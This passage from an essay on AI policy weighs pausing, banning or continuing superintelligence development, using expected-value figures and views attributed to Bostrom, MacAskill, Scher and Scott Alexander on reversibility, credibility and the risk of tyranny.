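| Halt, then build at 2% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Never build | 1 | 1 |

If people wrongly believe that superintelligence is safe, they lose 8.7 by building now instead of waiting. If they wrongly believe in doom, they lose 1 by halting for a while, but 8.8 by never building. So a mistaken belief in doom does much less damage if people can reverse the resulting policy. A permanent ban looks better if the prize is smaller. If *g* were only 0.1, never building at a 2% risk would lose less than 0.1.

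Bostrom worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban, and that the system needed to enforce it could push the world toward totalitarianism. A pause could also move research to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If chips kept improving during the pause, progress could be dangerously sudden when it ended. Scher and colleagues think the present path is more likely than a pause to lead to tyranny, because a few people might control the first superintelligence if it obeyed anyone. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success and experts agreed that their methods worked, but they leave the exact conditions open.

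A false claim of near-certain doom can also do harm before any government acts on it. MacAskill fears that people will decide a worldwide ban is impossible and conclude that nothing else is worth trying, as he thinks some people have done about climate change. He describes trying to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety. The person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered this a dumb idea, and was annoyed to keep hearing about it. That is only one conversation, but it shows how a demand for a halt can reduce support for less drastic measures.

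Anyone who believes that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone has a very strong reason to stop people from building it, so that belief doesn't imply fatalism. Fatalism follows more easily from unconditional predictions, such as the 99.5% that Yudkowsky gave Roose.

Warnings can lose credibility too. Bostrom points out that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the public may ignore the next warning. In his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander describes a disagreement about how to avoid this. Moderates think cautious language keeps them on good terms with companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a plain warning. He notes that each side says what it believes and also thinks its own message is better publicity, which is a reason to be a little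 suspicious of both.

People can regain lost credibility and governments can repeal bad laws, though both may take a long time. The 62 million people who die each year can't come back, so Bostrom's argument deserves an answer even from those who find his 97% absurd. But extinction would kill the people he hopes to save along with everyone else, and no one would be left to correct the mistake. A government that is told superintelligence is almost certainly safe should therefore ask for much stronger evidence before allowing anyone to build it than before ordering a delay that it can end.
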